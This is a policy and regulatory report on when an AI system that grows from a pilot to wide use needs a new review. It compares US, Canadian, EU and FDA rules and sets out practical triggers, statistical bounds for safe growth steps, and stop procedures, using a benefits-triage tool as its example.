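The most important argument for expansion is that the system may replace a process that makes more errors. If officers wrongly decide 2% of claims and the system would reduce this to 1%, extending it to a million claims would prevent 10,000 errors. Most of those errors would still happen if the system stayed in two offices. Preventing them can justify expanding a high-stakes system, but it does not lower the stakes. Who bears the remaining errors also matters, because a claimant who applies again may get a different officer where officers decide claims, but will get the same system once the system decides them.

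### How fast each effect grows

| Effect | Example | How it grows |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failures | A hundred times the cases brings a hundred times the failures | In proportion to use |
| Votes changed by a fixed shift in opinion | One point is 100,000 votes in ten million | In proportion to use |
| Danger of the worst input | From one in a million to one in 10,000 with ten times the queries | Often faster at first, then levels off |
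| Rejection by every employer | Ten times as likely with each employer that joins | Faster than the number of employers |
| Failures among new groups | A hundred times the claims brings 240 times the failures | Faster, if the new cases are harder |
| Unchecked cases | None up to 48 a day, then every additional case | Appears when checkers run out of time |
| Attacks for profit | None below 20,000 claims | Appears when the attack pays |
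| Harm from switching off | Little until the authority gives up its spare officers | Appears when the old process can no longer cope |

Multiplying a pilot's failures by the planned increase in use gives a reasonable estimate only for ordinary failures among people similar to those in the pilot. The same calculation gives zero for attacks, cases that nobody checks, and harm from switching the system off, because the pilot was too small to have any.

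## Existing rules on when a changed system must be reviewed again

When the health authority extends its summariser from two officers to forty offices, whether it must review the system again depends on what the applicable rule counts as a change. Most rules describe a kind of change, such as a new purpose or a redesigned model, and leave the organisation to decide whether one has happened. A few set a numerical threshold, such as 45 million monthly users. Under most rules, growth alone does not clearly require a new review.

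### Rules for government systems

The US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 defines a "significant modification" as an update to an AI application, or to the conditions or context of its use, that meaningfully alters its impact and makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. The definition includes significant changes to the "context, scope, or intended purpose" of the use.

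Growth can meet this definition if it makes the old evaluation misleading. Suppose a pilot report states that officers check every summary against the full file. If the agency then adds forty offices where officers check only one summary in fifty, the report misleads anyone who relies on it. But if the new offices handle similar claims and check just as carefully, the agency could reasonably conclude that the growth is not a significant modification.

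The duty to reassess is worded more narrowly than the definition. An agency's impact assessment must include reassessment requirements for significant modifications "to an underlying AI system". An official could argue that adding forty offices changes how the agency uses the system but not the underlying system. The memorandum also gives no deadline or fixed interval for reassessment, so each agency sets its own schedule.

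The rule on waivers is clearer. If an agency's chief AI officer has waived a safeguard for a use, the officer must reassess the waiver after significant changes in the conditions or context of that use, and must certify every year that the waiver is still valid. Pilots are exempt only if they are limited in scale and duration, so a pilot that grows can lose its exemption.

The Government of Canada gives examples of changes that do and do not count:

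| Calls for a new assessment | Does not |
|---|---|
| Upgrading the system's analytical capabilities | Regular maintenance |
| Changing the population of clients affected | Retraining that does not significantly affect how the system works |
| Using the system for a related service | Security patches |
| Using it for a different service, including in another department | Moving it unchanged to a different host |

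The phrase "population of clients" could refer to who the clients are or how many there are. Extending the summariser to cities where many claimants need an interpreter would change who the clients are, while twice as many claims from the same kinds of people would change only how many there are. The first reading is more natural, since under the second a busy winter could require a new assessment, but it allows a system to grow a great deal without being reassessed.

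Canadian departments must also review their assessments on a schedule. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that have high service volumes, affect many clients, operate in a quickly changing environment, or are at Level III or IV. Under this advice, growth shortens the time between reviews but does not trigger one. Because the Canadian questionnaire has no question on the number of people affected, the new assessment may produce the same level as the old one.

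### Privacy rules that follow the risk

Article 35(11) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires an organisation, where necessary, to review whether its processing of personal data still matches its impact assessment, at least when the risk changes. The risk can change even if the software stays the same. For example, if staff in forty offices can open medical reports that only two officers could open before, a leak is more likely and the organisation should review its assessment.

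Growth can also make a first assessment mandatory. The regulation requires one for "large scale" processing of sensitive data such as health records. It sets no numerical threshold, although its preamble says that one doctor's patient records should not count as large-scale. A two-officer pilot might therefore need no assessment on this ground, but would need one if it grew into a national system. The regulation sets no deadline for the later review.

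California's rules are more specific. Since January 2026, regulations under the state's consumer privacy law have required businesses to assess certain uses of personal data before starting them, including automated decisions about jobs, housing and healthcare. A business must review each assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a "material change." A change is material if it creates new negative impacts, makes known ones larger or more likely, or weakens the safeguards.

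Suppose a retailer's screening tool goes from 10,000 job applicants a year to a million. A discriminatory fault could now harm a hundred times as many people, so the known impact has arguably become larger. The retailer could reply that the harm to each applicant is the same. The regulations' examples of material changes, such as a new purpose or numerous consumer complaints, do not settle this dispute.

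The three-year review requires the retailer to revisit the assessment even if it wins the argument. But by then, a system that grows by 10% a month would be about 31 times its original size.

### The AI Act compares a system with its first assessment

Before a provider sells a high-risk system in the EU, it must show that the system meets the AI Act's requirements, in a procedure called a conformity assessment. Under Article 3(23), a later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that first assessment and it does either of two things:

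- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements.
- It modifies the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed.

The modified system then counts as new and needs a new conformity assessment. As CERRE explains, a customer or other third party that makes the change becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

Growth alone, such as selling the same system to more customers, does not count as a change to the system. The older product rules that the Act draws on work similarly. Under the Commission's 2022 "Blue Guide" to EU product law, a modified product counts as new if its performance, purpose or type has changed in a way the first risk assessment did not foresee, and the hazard has changed or the risk has increased. A larger total risk therefore does not make a product new unless someone has modified it.

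Under the Blue Guide, a manufacturer reassessing a changed product can keep the tests and documents for the parts that the change does not affect. This weakens the objection that reassessment is always too expensive, but a provider still has to work out which parts are unaffected. That can be difficult with a language model, because one round of training may alter answers on unrelated subjects.

### A hiring tool extended to every job

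CERRE applies the definition of "substantial modification" to the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking job applicants. The provider had the tool assessed for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department then uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. These changes are likely to be a substantial modification if the first assessment did not already provide for them.

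Smaller changes are harder to judge:

- **More roles:** the retailer uses the same tool, with the same data, for every job it advertises.
- **Retraining:** HR retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications, and its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.
- **New settings:** HR changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using controls that the vendor supplied.
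- **New model:** the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool, which significantly affects its accuracy.

CERRE proposes that regulators look for new functions that bring new or greater risks, and for changes in output that significantly affect performance, bias, robustness or how well people can interpret the results. It does not decide these cases, but by its criteria the new model is the clearest case for a new assessment, unless the provider had planned for it. Whether retraining or new settings call for one would depend on measured results. For example, if new weights halved the number of women on the shortlist, that would be a reason for a new assessment even though the code was the same.

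Extending the tool to every role is the closest of the four changes to pure growth. CERRE says that a move from one use listed in Annex III to another can be presumed substantial, but that an expansion within a single listed use is ambiguous. The tool was assessed for filling entry-level shop jobs. Using it to choose accountants seems to go beyond that purpose, because nobody has tested whether it can identify good accountants. Using it on ten times as many applicants for shop jobs would stay within the purpose.

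The provider can influence whether a new review is needed by how it first describes the tool. If it has the tool assessed for "ranking applicants for all retail-company jobs", the accountants are already covered. CERRE calls this a strategic choice, since a broad first assessment means more work for the provider and less for its customers. A broad description should come with tests on the additional jobs. Otherwise, the provider avoids a later review without having examined what that review would have covered.

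Small updates can also add up. Suppose ten updates each raise the rate at which the tool wrongly rejects older applicants by 0.3 percentage points. The provider might fairly call each one minor, but together they raise the rate by three percentage points. CERRE suggests that regulators consider a periodic check for such cumulative change, while noting that it would add to the compliance burden. A provider that already tests every update could have little extra work, because it would only have to compare the results with the first assessed version as well as the previous one.

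The Commission may provide official answers in its planned guidelines on substantial modification. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists them, and they were still in preparation when CERRE published its paper in June 2026. Until the Commission publishes them, a provider that treats a borderline change as minor should record its reasons and the test results that support them.

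### Older systems that can keep growing

The high-risk rules in the European Union's AI Act begin to apply in December 2027 or August 2028. As amended in 2026, the Act covers high-risk systems already in use by then only if they later undergo "significant changes in their designs" (Article 111(2)).

Under the amendment's preamble (Council of the EU, 2026), a provider that has lawfully sold or put into service at least one unit before the date may keep supplying units of the same type and model without additional obligations, as long as the design does not change. A hiring tool with one customer in November 2027 could therefore have ten thousand by 2030 without ever going through the Act's conformity assessment.

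There is a reasonable case for this exemption, because without it a company that designed a product under the old law would have to rebuild or withdraw it on a fixed day, and its customers might lose a system that works. But the exemption also rewards a provider for launching shortly before the deadline and then leaving the design alone, even if a redesign would reduce errors. Many AI products change too often to keep the exemption for long, although their providers can argue about which changes are "significant".

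Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. This deadline applies to the health authority's summariser if it is high-risk, but not to a private employer's hiring tool.

### Changes approved in advance

Some arguments about updates can be avoided by settling them before the product goes on sale. In December 2022 the US Congress allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device. The manufacturer can later make the changes in the plan without a new application. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, a plan has three parts:

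1. **A description of the changes.** For example, the maker of an eye-screening tool might plan to retrain it for two new types of camera.
2. **A protocol for making them.** This covers the data, the retraining, the tests and the way the update will reach users. The maker might have to show that the new version still detects at least 90% of sight-threatening cases with each camera.
3. **An impact assessment.** The maker explains the benefits and risks of the changes and how it will control those risks.

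If the new version detects only 85% of cases, the maker may not release it under the plan. Changes outside the plan fall under the ordinary rules, which for most devices require a new submission before a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or before a major change in intended use. Neither the plan nor the ordinary rules require a submission when the maker sells the same tool to a thousand clinics instead of ten.

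The AI Act has a similar provision for systems that continue to learn after release. Under Article 43(4), changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment are not substantial modifications. The FDA reviews the plan for such changes, but under the Act, providers of most systems listed in Annex III carry out the conformity assessment themselves. A provider could therefore write a plan that allows extensive changes and approve it without outside review.

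A plan can also work exactly as intended for one system and disturb others. CERRE describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors:

- **System A** estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications before surgery.
- **System B** suggests doses of anaesthetic, and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
- **System C** watches patients on the ward. It uses tighter alert thresholds for A's high-risk patients and looser ones for the rest, to reduce false alarms.
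- **System D** helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly from C's estimates.

A's vendor recalibrates it on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The vendor declared this kind of update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But B and C may now receive risk scores outside the range their vendors tested.

Suppose the hospital operates on 10,000 patients a year, and the update reduces the share of patients A rates as high-risk from 20% to 12%. C would then apply its tighter thresholds to 800 fewer patients a year. Some of them may never have needed closer monitoring, but nobody has tested whether the looser thresholds are safe for them. An alert could come too late even though C's software hasn't changed and A has become more accurate.

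CERRE does not settle how the definition applies to such a chain or who would be responsible. It also finds that the Act has few rules on how companies should tell each other about modifications. The hospital is best placed to notice the problem, since each vendor may know only its own product. It can use its contracts to ask vendors for notice of updates, and it can retest the later systems when an earlier one changes.

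### Numbers of users

The EU's Digital Services Act imposes stricter duties on online platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The duties apply once the Commission designates the service, and they include a yearly assessment of systemic risks, measures to reduce those risks and an independent audit. The service must also assess its risks before it introduces any function likely to have a critical impact on them.

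ChatGPT joined this group on 31 August 2026, when the European Commission designated it a "very large online search engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, and the risks it must assess include harm to minors, mental well-being and elections. It had reported about 159.1 million average monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*), three and a half times the threshold.

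The designation came well after the growth in users. OpenAI reported an average of 41.3 million search users for the six months to March 2025, just under the 45 million threshold, and 120.4 million for the six months to September 2025. The stricter duties will begin about fifteen months after the end of that second period. Most of the delay was the wait for the Commission's decision, but averaging users over six months added some, and the law allows another four months for compliance.

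The Commission also had to decide what kind of service ChatGPT was. Vermeulen and Lemoine had argued since 2023 that a version with web access could fit the legal definition of a search engine (*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026). They point out that the 159.1 million search users are only part of ChatGPT's audience. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads the designation as covering ChatGPT's retrieval of information but not its conversational functions.

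If Stan is right, the new duties may not cover some of the most dangerous uses, since a person who discusses suicide with ChatGPT may never use its search function. ChatGPT came under closer supervision because of its number of users, but its legal category may determine which conversations OpenAI has to assess.

For general-purpose models, the AI Act uses another number, 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Once at least that many have access to a model, Annex XIII presumes that the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market. This impact is one of the criteria the Commission considers when deciding whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk. Growth past 10,000 can therefore support a designation but does not cause one automatically, because the Commission also considers matters such as the model's capabilities, size and number of end users.

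### Amounts of computing

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that it will, and can argue that the model is an exception. A model below the threshold is not presumed to pose systemic risk, however many people use it, but the Commission can still designate it as one that does under Annex XIII.

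Under a related rule in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For an original trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the modification would have to use more than 10²⁵. If the company cannot find out the original figure and the original is a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

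This threshold is easy to calculate but can miss dangerous changes. A company might use 10²⁰ operations to train a model to stop refusing harmful requests. That is one 300,000th of the computing used to train the original model in the example, far below the one-third threshold. The rule works better for finding companies that have effectively built a new model than for finding changes that make an existing one less safe.

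### A precedent from medicine factories

Drug regulation sets a threshold for growth relative to what the manufacturer has tested. The FDA's 1995 guidance SUPAC-IR covers ordinary tablets and capsules whose makers change the manufacturing process after approval. A larger batch can cause problems even with the same recipe, because a bigger mixer may blend the ingredients less evenly.

The baseline is the pilot batch, or "biobatch", which the company used to support its application. The company can report an increase of up to ten times that size in its annual report, provided it uses the same kind of equipment and the same procedures. For larger batches, it must file a supplement to its application and provide more evidence, including three months of accelerated stability tests, but it does not have to repeat its studies in people.

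Suppose the tested batch contained 100,000 tablets, and the company increases its batches first to 800,000 and then to 6.4 million. Each increase is eightfold, but the second brings the batch to 64 times the tested size, so the stricter filing applies. The company cannot avoid the threshold by growing in small steps, because each new batch size is compared with the tested batch. The AI Act has no equivalent rule for growth in use.

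This precedent is indirect because the rule concerns the size of a batch, not the number of patients. A company can sell a hundred times as many tablets without any filing under SUPAC-IR if it makes more batches of the original size. If one batch is faulty, the others may be fine. An AI system is more like a single growing batch, since every case goes through the same model and one fault can affect them all. That makes a limit on growth more relevant to AI, but it does not show that ten is the right multiple.

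### The rules side by side

| Rule | What triggers a review or stricter duties | Is growth alone enough? | Who decides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | A change that makes earlier evaluations misleading | Arguably, if it has that effect | The agency | The agency sets its own |
| Canada's directive | A change in functionality or scope, or a scheduled review | Unclear if the clients are of the same kind | The department | The department sets its own |
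| AI Act, Article 3(23) | An unforeseen change that affects compliance or purpose | No | The provider first, then the authorities | Before the modified system goes on the market or into service |
| AI Act, Article 111(2) | A significant design change to an older system | No | The provider first, then the authorities | At the change; 2 August 2030 for public authorities' systems |
| GDPR, Article 35(11) | A change in the risk | Yes, if it raises the risk | The organisation | None |
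| California's privacy rules | A material change, or the passing of three years | Arguably, if it makes known harms larger or more likely | The business | 45 days after a material change |
| FDA rules for devices | A significant change outside an approved plan | No | The manufacturer first, then the FDA | Before selling the changed device |
| Digital Services Act | 45 million average monthly EU users | Yes | The Commission | Four months after notice of designation |
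| AI Act, Annex XIII | A Commission decision; 10,000 business users count towards it | No, but it can contribute | The Commission | None for the decision |
| AI Act, systemic-risk presumption | More than 10²⁵ training operations | No | The law presumes it; the provider can contest it | Notice within two weeks |
| One-third rule | A modification that uses over a third of the original computing | No | The company that modifies the model | When it releases the modified model |
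| SUPAC-IR | A batch over ten times the tested size | Yes for batch size, no for total sales | The manufacturer files, the FDA reviews | When it makes the change |

### Descriptions and numbers compared

A description can identify a dangerous change even if it affects few people. If the retailer starts using its hiring tool to decide which of its 300 employees to dismiss, that change of purpose matters more than another 10,000 applications for shop jobs, but no threshold based on the number of users would detect it. Descriptions also cover changes that nobody thought to count, such as the removal of a human check.

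The main weakness of rules that describe which changes need a new review is that the organisation usually makes the first decision about whether a change fits the description. It has the same reason to decide "no" as it had to choose a low grade originally. Honest officials can disagree about what words such as "material", "significant" and "scope" mean, and a manager who wants to avoid a review can use that ambiguity to argue against one. A rule without a deadline is weaker still, because the organisation can keep postponing the decision without ever giving a wrong answer.

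A numerical threshold is easier for outsiders to check, but it gives organisations a reason to stay just below it. Many French labour-law duties start at 50 employees, and *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found an unusual concentration of firms just under that size. An AI developer could stop training at 9 × 10²⁴ operations to stay under a threshold of 10²⁵. Staying below a user threshold is less attractive because it means turning customers away. ChatGPT's search function, for example, passed the threshold of 45 million users and kept growing.

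Companies can still dispute how to count. The online fashion shop Zalando had over 83 million monthly users in the EU but argued that only around 30 million counted, because the rest had not seen products from outside sellers. In September 2025 the EU's General Court rejected this argument because Zalando could not show which users had seen those products. A numerical rule therefore needs a definition of what to count and someone other than the company to check the result.

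The number of users is also a poor guide to how serious a service's harms could be. A companion chatbot with 44 million teenage users would fall below the Digital Services Act's threshold, while a recipe search engine with 46 million users would exceed it. Lowering the threshold for all services would bring in the chatbot, but also many more services that are harmless. A lower threshold only for services aimed at children would be more precise, but it would depend on a description of the service as well as a number.

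Several of the stronger rules combine different kinds of trigger. Under the Digital Services Act, a numerical threshold starts the stricter duties, and a description of qualifying changes determines when a service must assess its risks between the yearly reviews. SUPAC-IR allows a tenfold increase only if the equipment and procedures stay the same. California requires a business to reopen its assessment after a material change, and after three years even if the business never acknowledges one.

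## Setting review triggers for a system that will grow

Most legal rules do not clearly require a new review when a system simply handles more cases. An organisation that expects its system to grow therefore has to set its own triggers, and it should do so before growth begins:

1. Record the reviewed limits.
2. Attach a trigger to each limit, and add triggers for incidents, complaints and elapsed time.
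3. Decide for each trigger whether growth must wait for the review.
4. Name the people who can stop the system.
5. Work out how large the next increase may be.
6. Set a waiting period long enough for failures to come to light.
7. Match the depth of each review to its trigger.

Official policy often omits review triggers. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examined the policies that govern AI systems after the US military has bought them, and found that their main shortfall was a lack of decision gates and triggers.

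### ISO/IEC 42005

The international standard on this subject, ISO/IEC 42005, appeared in May 2025. It gives guidance on assessing how an AI system affects people and society, and organisations do not need certification to use it, according to the law firm CMS's *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*. The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), advises organisations to consider a new assessment when any of these change:

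- the intended use or the users
- customers' expectations
- the system itself, including its data, type, complexity or performance
- the environment in which it operates
- the surrounding context, such as laws, contracts, internal policies, interested parties, and the places and sectors in which the organisation works

The list is open-ended, but it does not include volume. It would cover opening an office in a new city, but not sending ten times as many claims through the existing offices, unless the increase changed performance or working conditions. An organisation that copies the list into its own policy should therefore add a volume threshold for review.

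The draft also advises organisations to finish the assessment before making the change. That works for planned changes, but a surge in claims or a serious error comes without notice, so some triggers have to apply after the event.

### Recording the limits

Suppose a national benefits office receives 300,000 claims every three months. It has tried a triage tool on 3,000 of them. The tool sorts each claim into an urgent, standard or slow queue, and an officer confirms the choice. A serious failure occurs when an urgent claim ends up in the slow queue and leaves someone without income for weeks.

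The office needs to write that definition down before it counts anything. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that the results of comparing language models depended on what the testers counted as a failure.

After the trial, the office's list of limits and triggers might look like this:

| | Covered by the last review | Trigger | During the new review |
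|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 3,000 claims in three months | Any plan to exceed this | Growth waits |
| Population | Working-age adults, 2% of whom need an interpreter | A new group, or an interpreter share above 4% | Growth waits |
| Places | Two offices | A third office | The new office waits |
| Functions | Sorting into three queues | Any new function, such as suggesting a refusal | The function waits |
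| Role in the decision | Officers confirm every queue and change 8% | Automatic sorting, or officers changing fewer than 4% | Growth waits |
| Staff per case | One officer for 40 claims a day | More than 50 claims per officer | Growth waits |
| Connected systems | The case database | A link to another system, such as payments | The link waits |
| Incidents | No serious failure | One serious failure | Growth stops at once |
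| Complaints | Four a month | Eight in a month | Growth may continue for two weeks |
| Time | Review dated 1 March | Twelve months without a review | Growth may continue for 30 days |

Growth may continue within limits that a review has already approved if the trigger is only weak evidence of a problem. For example, if the office normally gets four complaints a month, it will get eight or more by chance about one month in twenty, so stopping growth every time would be excessive. Growth has to wait when the change would expose people to something nobody has examined, or when a failure has already happened.

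The trigger on officers' changes is less obvious. If officers used to move 8% of claims to another queue and now move 3%, the tool may have improved, or the officers may have stopped checking its choices. The office can find out by having a second officer sort a sample of claims without seeing the tool's choices.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists similar signals for hospitals, including clusters of cases in which clinicians overrode the system, near misses and changes in processing time. It combines weekly or monthly reviews with extra reviews after incidents, sudden shifts in performance or updates. Thresholds also go out of date. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends recalibrating them at fixed intervals, such as monthly or quarterly, and after major changes. It also recommends using user reports to catch what automatic monitoring misses.

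### Who can stop the system

A trigger is of little use if the person who sees it needs permission to act. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which analyses much larger dangers, points out that a detected hazard may go unaddressed if nobody has usable authority to intervene. The benefits office could let the duty manager and a deputy stop the tool at any hour, and let each local manager stop it in their own office. Someone else who is not responsible for the project's launch date, such as the head of benefits, should decide whether to restart it.

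While the tool is still small, the office should practice stopping it to check whether the switch works and whether enough officers remain to sort the claims by hand.

Stopping the tool does not help the people it has already harmed. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that restoring the old version of a software agent does not reverse what the new one did in the outside world, so systems whose actions have consequences need a separate procedure to undo them. For the benefits office, this means keeping a record of every claim the tool sorted, so that officers can go back through the slow queue and pay the people who should have been in the urgent one.

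### The size of a safe step

After *n* cases without a serious failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. If the next stage has *k* times as many cases as the trial, the expected number of failures in it is at most:

kn × 3/n = 3k

A tenfold increase in cases means accepting up to 30 expected failures, whether it goes from 300 to 3,000 or from 30,000 to 300,000. A larger trial gives a lower upper limit on the failure rate, but multiplying its size by ten also adds more cases. Its advantage is that fewer steps remain before full use.

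The formula also works in reverse. If the office decides that it could accept up to nine failures in a stage, it divides nine by three and may triple its volume. Nine is a limit on the expected number of failures, and the actual number could be higher by chance. When six failures are expected, ten or more will occur about one time in twelve.

If the trial had failures, the bound is higher. The exact values are in a statistical table, *Confidence limits for the expectation*:

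| Serious failures in the last stage | Upper bound for the next stage | Largest step if nine are acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0k | 3 times |
| 1 | 4.7k | 1.9 times |
| 2 | 6.3k | 1.4 times |
| 3 | 7.75k | 1.2 times |
| 4 | 9.15k | No growth |

The rule therefore slows growth as failures appear, and with a budget of nine it stops growth at the fourth failure. It depends on the same four assumptions as the 3/*n* bound.

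Cases are only approximately independent when one decision affects the next (Salako and Muhammad, 2026, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*).

Counting a trial's clean record towards a wider launch assumes that the population stays the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how far a clean record carries over when a self-driving car moves from winter to summer conditions in the same city. In its example, the assessor was 90% confident that the new conditions were no more dangerous, yet 1,000 clean cases from the old setting replaced only about 120 in the new one. That ratio depends on the numbers chosen for the example, but it is a useful warning for an office that wants to count its trial in a quiet town towards a launch in the capital.

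**Staff notice the failures.** If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 6k. The records also need to distinguish between types of failure. Salako and Muhammad showed that records which only count failures can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. The triage tool can wrongly hurry a claim or wrongly delay one, and the office should count these errors separately because only a delay leaves someone without money.

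A forecast based on a system's past record assumes that the system stays the same. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that a steadily improving record does not show that the latest update is an improvement. An update could sharply raise the failure rate, and a forecast based on the trend would not change until the next failure.

### From 3,000 claims to 300,000

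Suppose the trial of the triage tool had no serious failures. Claimants have time to appeal, and the office needs about four months after the end of a stage to hear from nearly all of those who will. Each stage therefore takes three months of use and four of waiting. The office can choose between these plans:

| Growth at each step | Steps to 300,000 | Expected failures risked at each step | Months before full use begins |
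|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 7 | Up to 6 | 49 |
| Tripling | 5 | Up to 9 | 35 |
| Tenfold | 2 | Up to 30 | 14 |

The last step is smaller than the others when the office doubles or triples. Going straight to 300,000 would risk up to 300 failures.

The numbers for the steps should not be added together. Each assumes the worst failure rate still consistent with the previous stage, and a tool that bad would almost certainly produce failures in the next one. If six failures are expected, the chance of seeing none is about one in 400. The office would see the failures and stop growing long before the seventh step.

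The waiting period matters because, until appeals arrive, a stage with failures looks the same as a stage without them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to evidence about medical harm, advises readers of a study that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked and how long they followed the patients. The figures in the table apply only if officers sort claims by hand during the wait. If the tool keeps running, the claims it sorts in that time count toward the stage too. After the first doubling, four more months would add 8,000 claims to the 6,000 in the stage, and the failures risked would rise from 6 to 14. In the later stages, a pause may take more officers than the office has, so the office may have to accept the higher number of failures risked or take a smaller step.

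The office also needs a separate trigger for claimants who need an interpreter. They made up 2% of the trial, or 60 people, so the tool could be failing 5% of them even if the trial found no failures.

Now suppose the office doubles its volume to 6,000 claims by adding a large city, and the share from people who need an interpreter rises to 20%. Claims from this group increase twentyfold, from 60 to 1,200, with up to 60 expected failures. A trigger at 120 claims from this group would stop the expansion until someone had checked.

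Tripling seems a reasonable choice for this tool. The office can make an emergency payment when it discovers a misplaced claim, so most of these failures do limited harm if it finds them quickly. The office could also keep claimants who face eviction out of the first stages, since a late payment may cost them their home. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* suggests several ways to restrict an early stage besides limiting the number of cases, including limits on which users it covers, which tools and data the system may use, and how long it may run.

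### When the harm is grave or irreversible

Suppose the tool also sorts messages from claimants, and a failure means that a suicide threat waits in a queue over a weekend. After 3,000 messages without a failure, the 95% upper bound on failures in the next 3,000 is three, even without growth. The office would need 90,000 messages without a failure to bring that bound down to 0.1, and it can't collect them without exposing people to the risk it is trying to measure. At 99.9% confidence, the bound after a clean trial rises from 3k to 6.9k, where k is the number of future messages divided by the number in the trial.

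For such harms a clean record can't justify growth by itself. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculated how much an assessor must already believe before the record is enough. Their assessor starts with some confidence that the system has no dangerous faults, then sees a period without accidents, and wants a 95% chance that the next period will have none either:

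| Next period compared with the past | Confidence needed at the start |
|---|---|
| Same size | 82% |
| 5 times as large | 92% |
| 10 times as large | 93% |
| 100 times as large | 95% |

For the hundredfold step, the assessor needs to be about as confident before the trial as after it, because the trial adds almost nothing to that confidence. The decision therefore rests on what the assessor believed at the start.

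Bishop and colleagues think their method suits simple vehicles in controlled places, such as a truck in a mine. They do not expect anyone to have the initial confidence it requires in a car for public roads, and that confidence would be just as hard to defend for a language model that reads distressed messages. The better course is to make the failure less harmful. If a trained person reads every message within an hour, a mistake by the tool causes a delay of an hour at most, and the office can base its growth steps on the failures that both the tool and the reader miss. The number of readers then becomes one of the reviewed limits, and the office has to hire enough of them before it expands the system.

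Their paper also supports gradual growth. In one example, a maker has run five test vehicles for two years without an accident and then starts adding ten a month. The period for which it can be 95% confident of no accidents drops to 10 months, because a larger fleet sooner reaches the amount of driving that the evidence covers. If the maker adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the period never falls below 15.4 months.

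### How deep each review should go

A full reassessment for every trigger would take so much time that people would start to avoid the triggers. The office could use three depths:

| Depth | Typical triggers | Work |
|---|---|---|
| One-page check, a day | A month with many complaints; twelve months without a review | Compare current figures with every reviewed limit, and read the complaints |
| Focused review, about two weeks | A planned increase in volume; a third office; a new model version; a serious failure with a known cause | Retest the part that changed, examine results by group, and check staffing and the stop procedure |
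| Full reassessment, one to three months | A new function; automatic sorting; a new group of claimants; a serious failure nobody can explain | Write a new description, assign a new grade, consult claimants and set new limits |

The one-page check needs a rule that the office starts a focused review if any answer is "no" or "unknown". Without that rule, a manager could approve even the largest change using only the one-page check. The ISO/IEC draft similarly includes a brief assessment to determine whether a system needs a full one.

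### How triggers fail

Small increases can add up. Suppose the office requires a review for any increase above 25%, and a manager raises the claim volume by 20% on ten occasions. No single increase reaches the threshold, but the tool now handles about six times as many claims. The office should compare each new volume with the volume at the last review, not with the volume before the last change. An auditor can spot the problem by looking for files with many change notes and no recent review.

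Some triggers are written down but never monitored. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA included a plan for monitoring after launch. The paper describes existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive. This may be partly because the methods are unsettled. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, found repeated calls for more guidance in three workshops and a literature review. If nobody can produce last month's figure for a trigger, that is a sign it isn't being monitored. For volume, a simple remedy is to have the software refuse any claim above the limit until someone enters the date of a new review.

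A review process that would approve any system is hard to recognise, because good systems also pass. Even if reviews work properly and one in ten should lead to a change, twenty approvals in a row would happen about 12% of the time. It is a better sign if reviews end just before a launch date that managers already announced, or if no reviewer has ever asked for more evidence. Before each review, the office can require the reviewer to write down which results would lead to a refusal. It can also slip in an old file with a known fault to see whether the reviewer finds it.

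If there are too many triggers, staff will learn to close alerts unread. For example, if the office checks 40 indicators a week and each gives a false alarm 5% of the time, staff get two false alarms a week, or about 100 a year. A log full of alerts closed within seconds is a sign of this problem. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends choosing monitoring rules by weighing the burden of false alarms against the harm from late detection. An alarm for minor delays can therefore wait until there have been two bad weeks in a row, while one serious failure should raise an alarm at once, however rarely that happens.

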